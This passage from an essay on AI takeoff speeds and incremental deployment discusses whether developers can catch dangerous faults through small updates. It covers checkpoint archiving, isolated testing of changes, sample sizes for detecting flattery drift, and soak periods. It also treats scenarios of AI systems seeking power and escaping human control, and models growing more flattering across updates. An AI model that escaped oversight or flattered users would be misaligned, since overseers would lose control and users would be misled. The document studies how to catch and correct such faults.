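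Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Yudkowsky's related objection that progress may look smooth only in retrospect, once people know which measure to plot. A developer watching the wrong measure might see 1,000 small improvements and miss the one that gave the model a dangerous new option.

Carlsmith thinks people should aim to avoid some critical tries by making sure that no single AI could ever defeat everyone else. He also considers cases where several AIs seek power separately. If one escapes human control six months before another, people have more time to deal with the first than if the escapes are days apart. Faster updates would help only if people noticed the first escape and could repair the remaining systems before another escaped.

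Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a 2026 post, *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. Several commenters pointed out that the dispute is about whether developers can learn enough beforehand, not whether they can learn anything. One commenter described failure as a system going off course faster than its controllers can correct it. His examples include the Mars Observer spacecraft, in which vapour built up for 11 months without any sensor detecting it. More frequent updates can speed up both correction and drift, but they don't help developers correct a fault that no one measures.

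In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between benefits and risks shifted. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, thought the company's later post on safety subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If it is hard to recognise when deployment has become too dangerous, that evidence may not exist when the company needs it.

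### When small steps help

Small updates can make correction easier for faults that people can survive and learn from, if the developer archives its checkpoints. A year's worth would take up about 1.75 petabytes at 1 terabyte each. The developer could save space by keeping every checkpoint for three months and one a day after that, which would still narrow down the source of an older fault to about five updates. The developer would also have to save the rest of each configuration.

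The developer should also change one thing at a time where possible. *AI Assurance* (2026) considers changing a model and its prompt together the riskiest kind of update, and advises testing each change separately before testing the combination. The combined test matters because the changes to GPT-4o each looked beneficial when tested separately. In online training, every update includes new user data, but the developer can still avoid changing the reward, the prompt and the harness on the same day.

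Comparing checkpoints with a fixed reference version reveals the gradual faults that repeated halving misattributes. In the flattery example, detecting the half-point rise from one update would take about 58,000 answers from each version, at a 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting the full rise, from 10% in the original to 34% in the last checkpoint, would take about 43 answers from each.

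Catching slow faults also requires pauses between updates that are longer than the faults take to appear. A holdout group provides such a pause without stopping updates for everyone else. Anthropic has promised *soak periods* for any change to Claude Code that might make it less capable, meaning the change has to run for a while before wider release. These will help only if the tests are broad enough. Anthropic tested the word limits for weeks, but those tests were too narrow.
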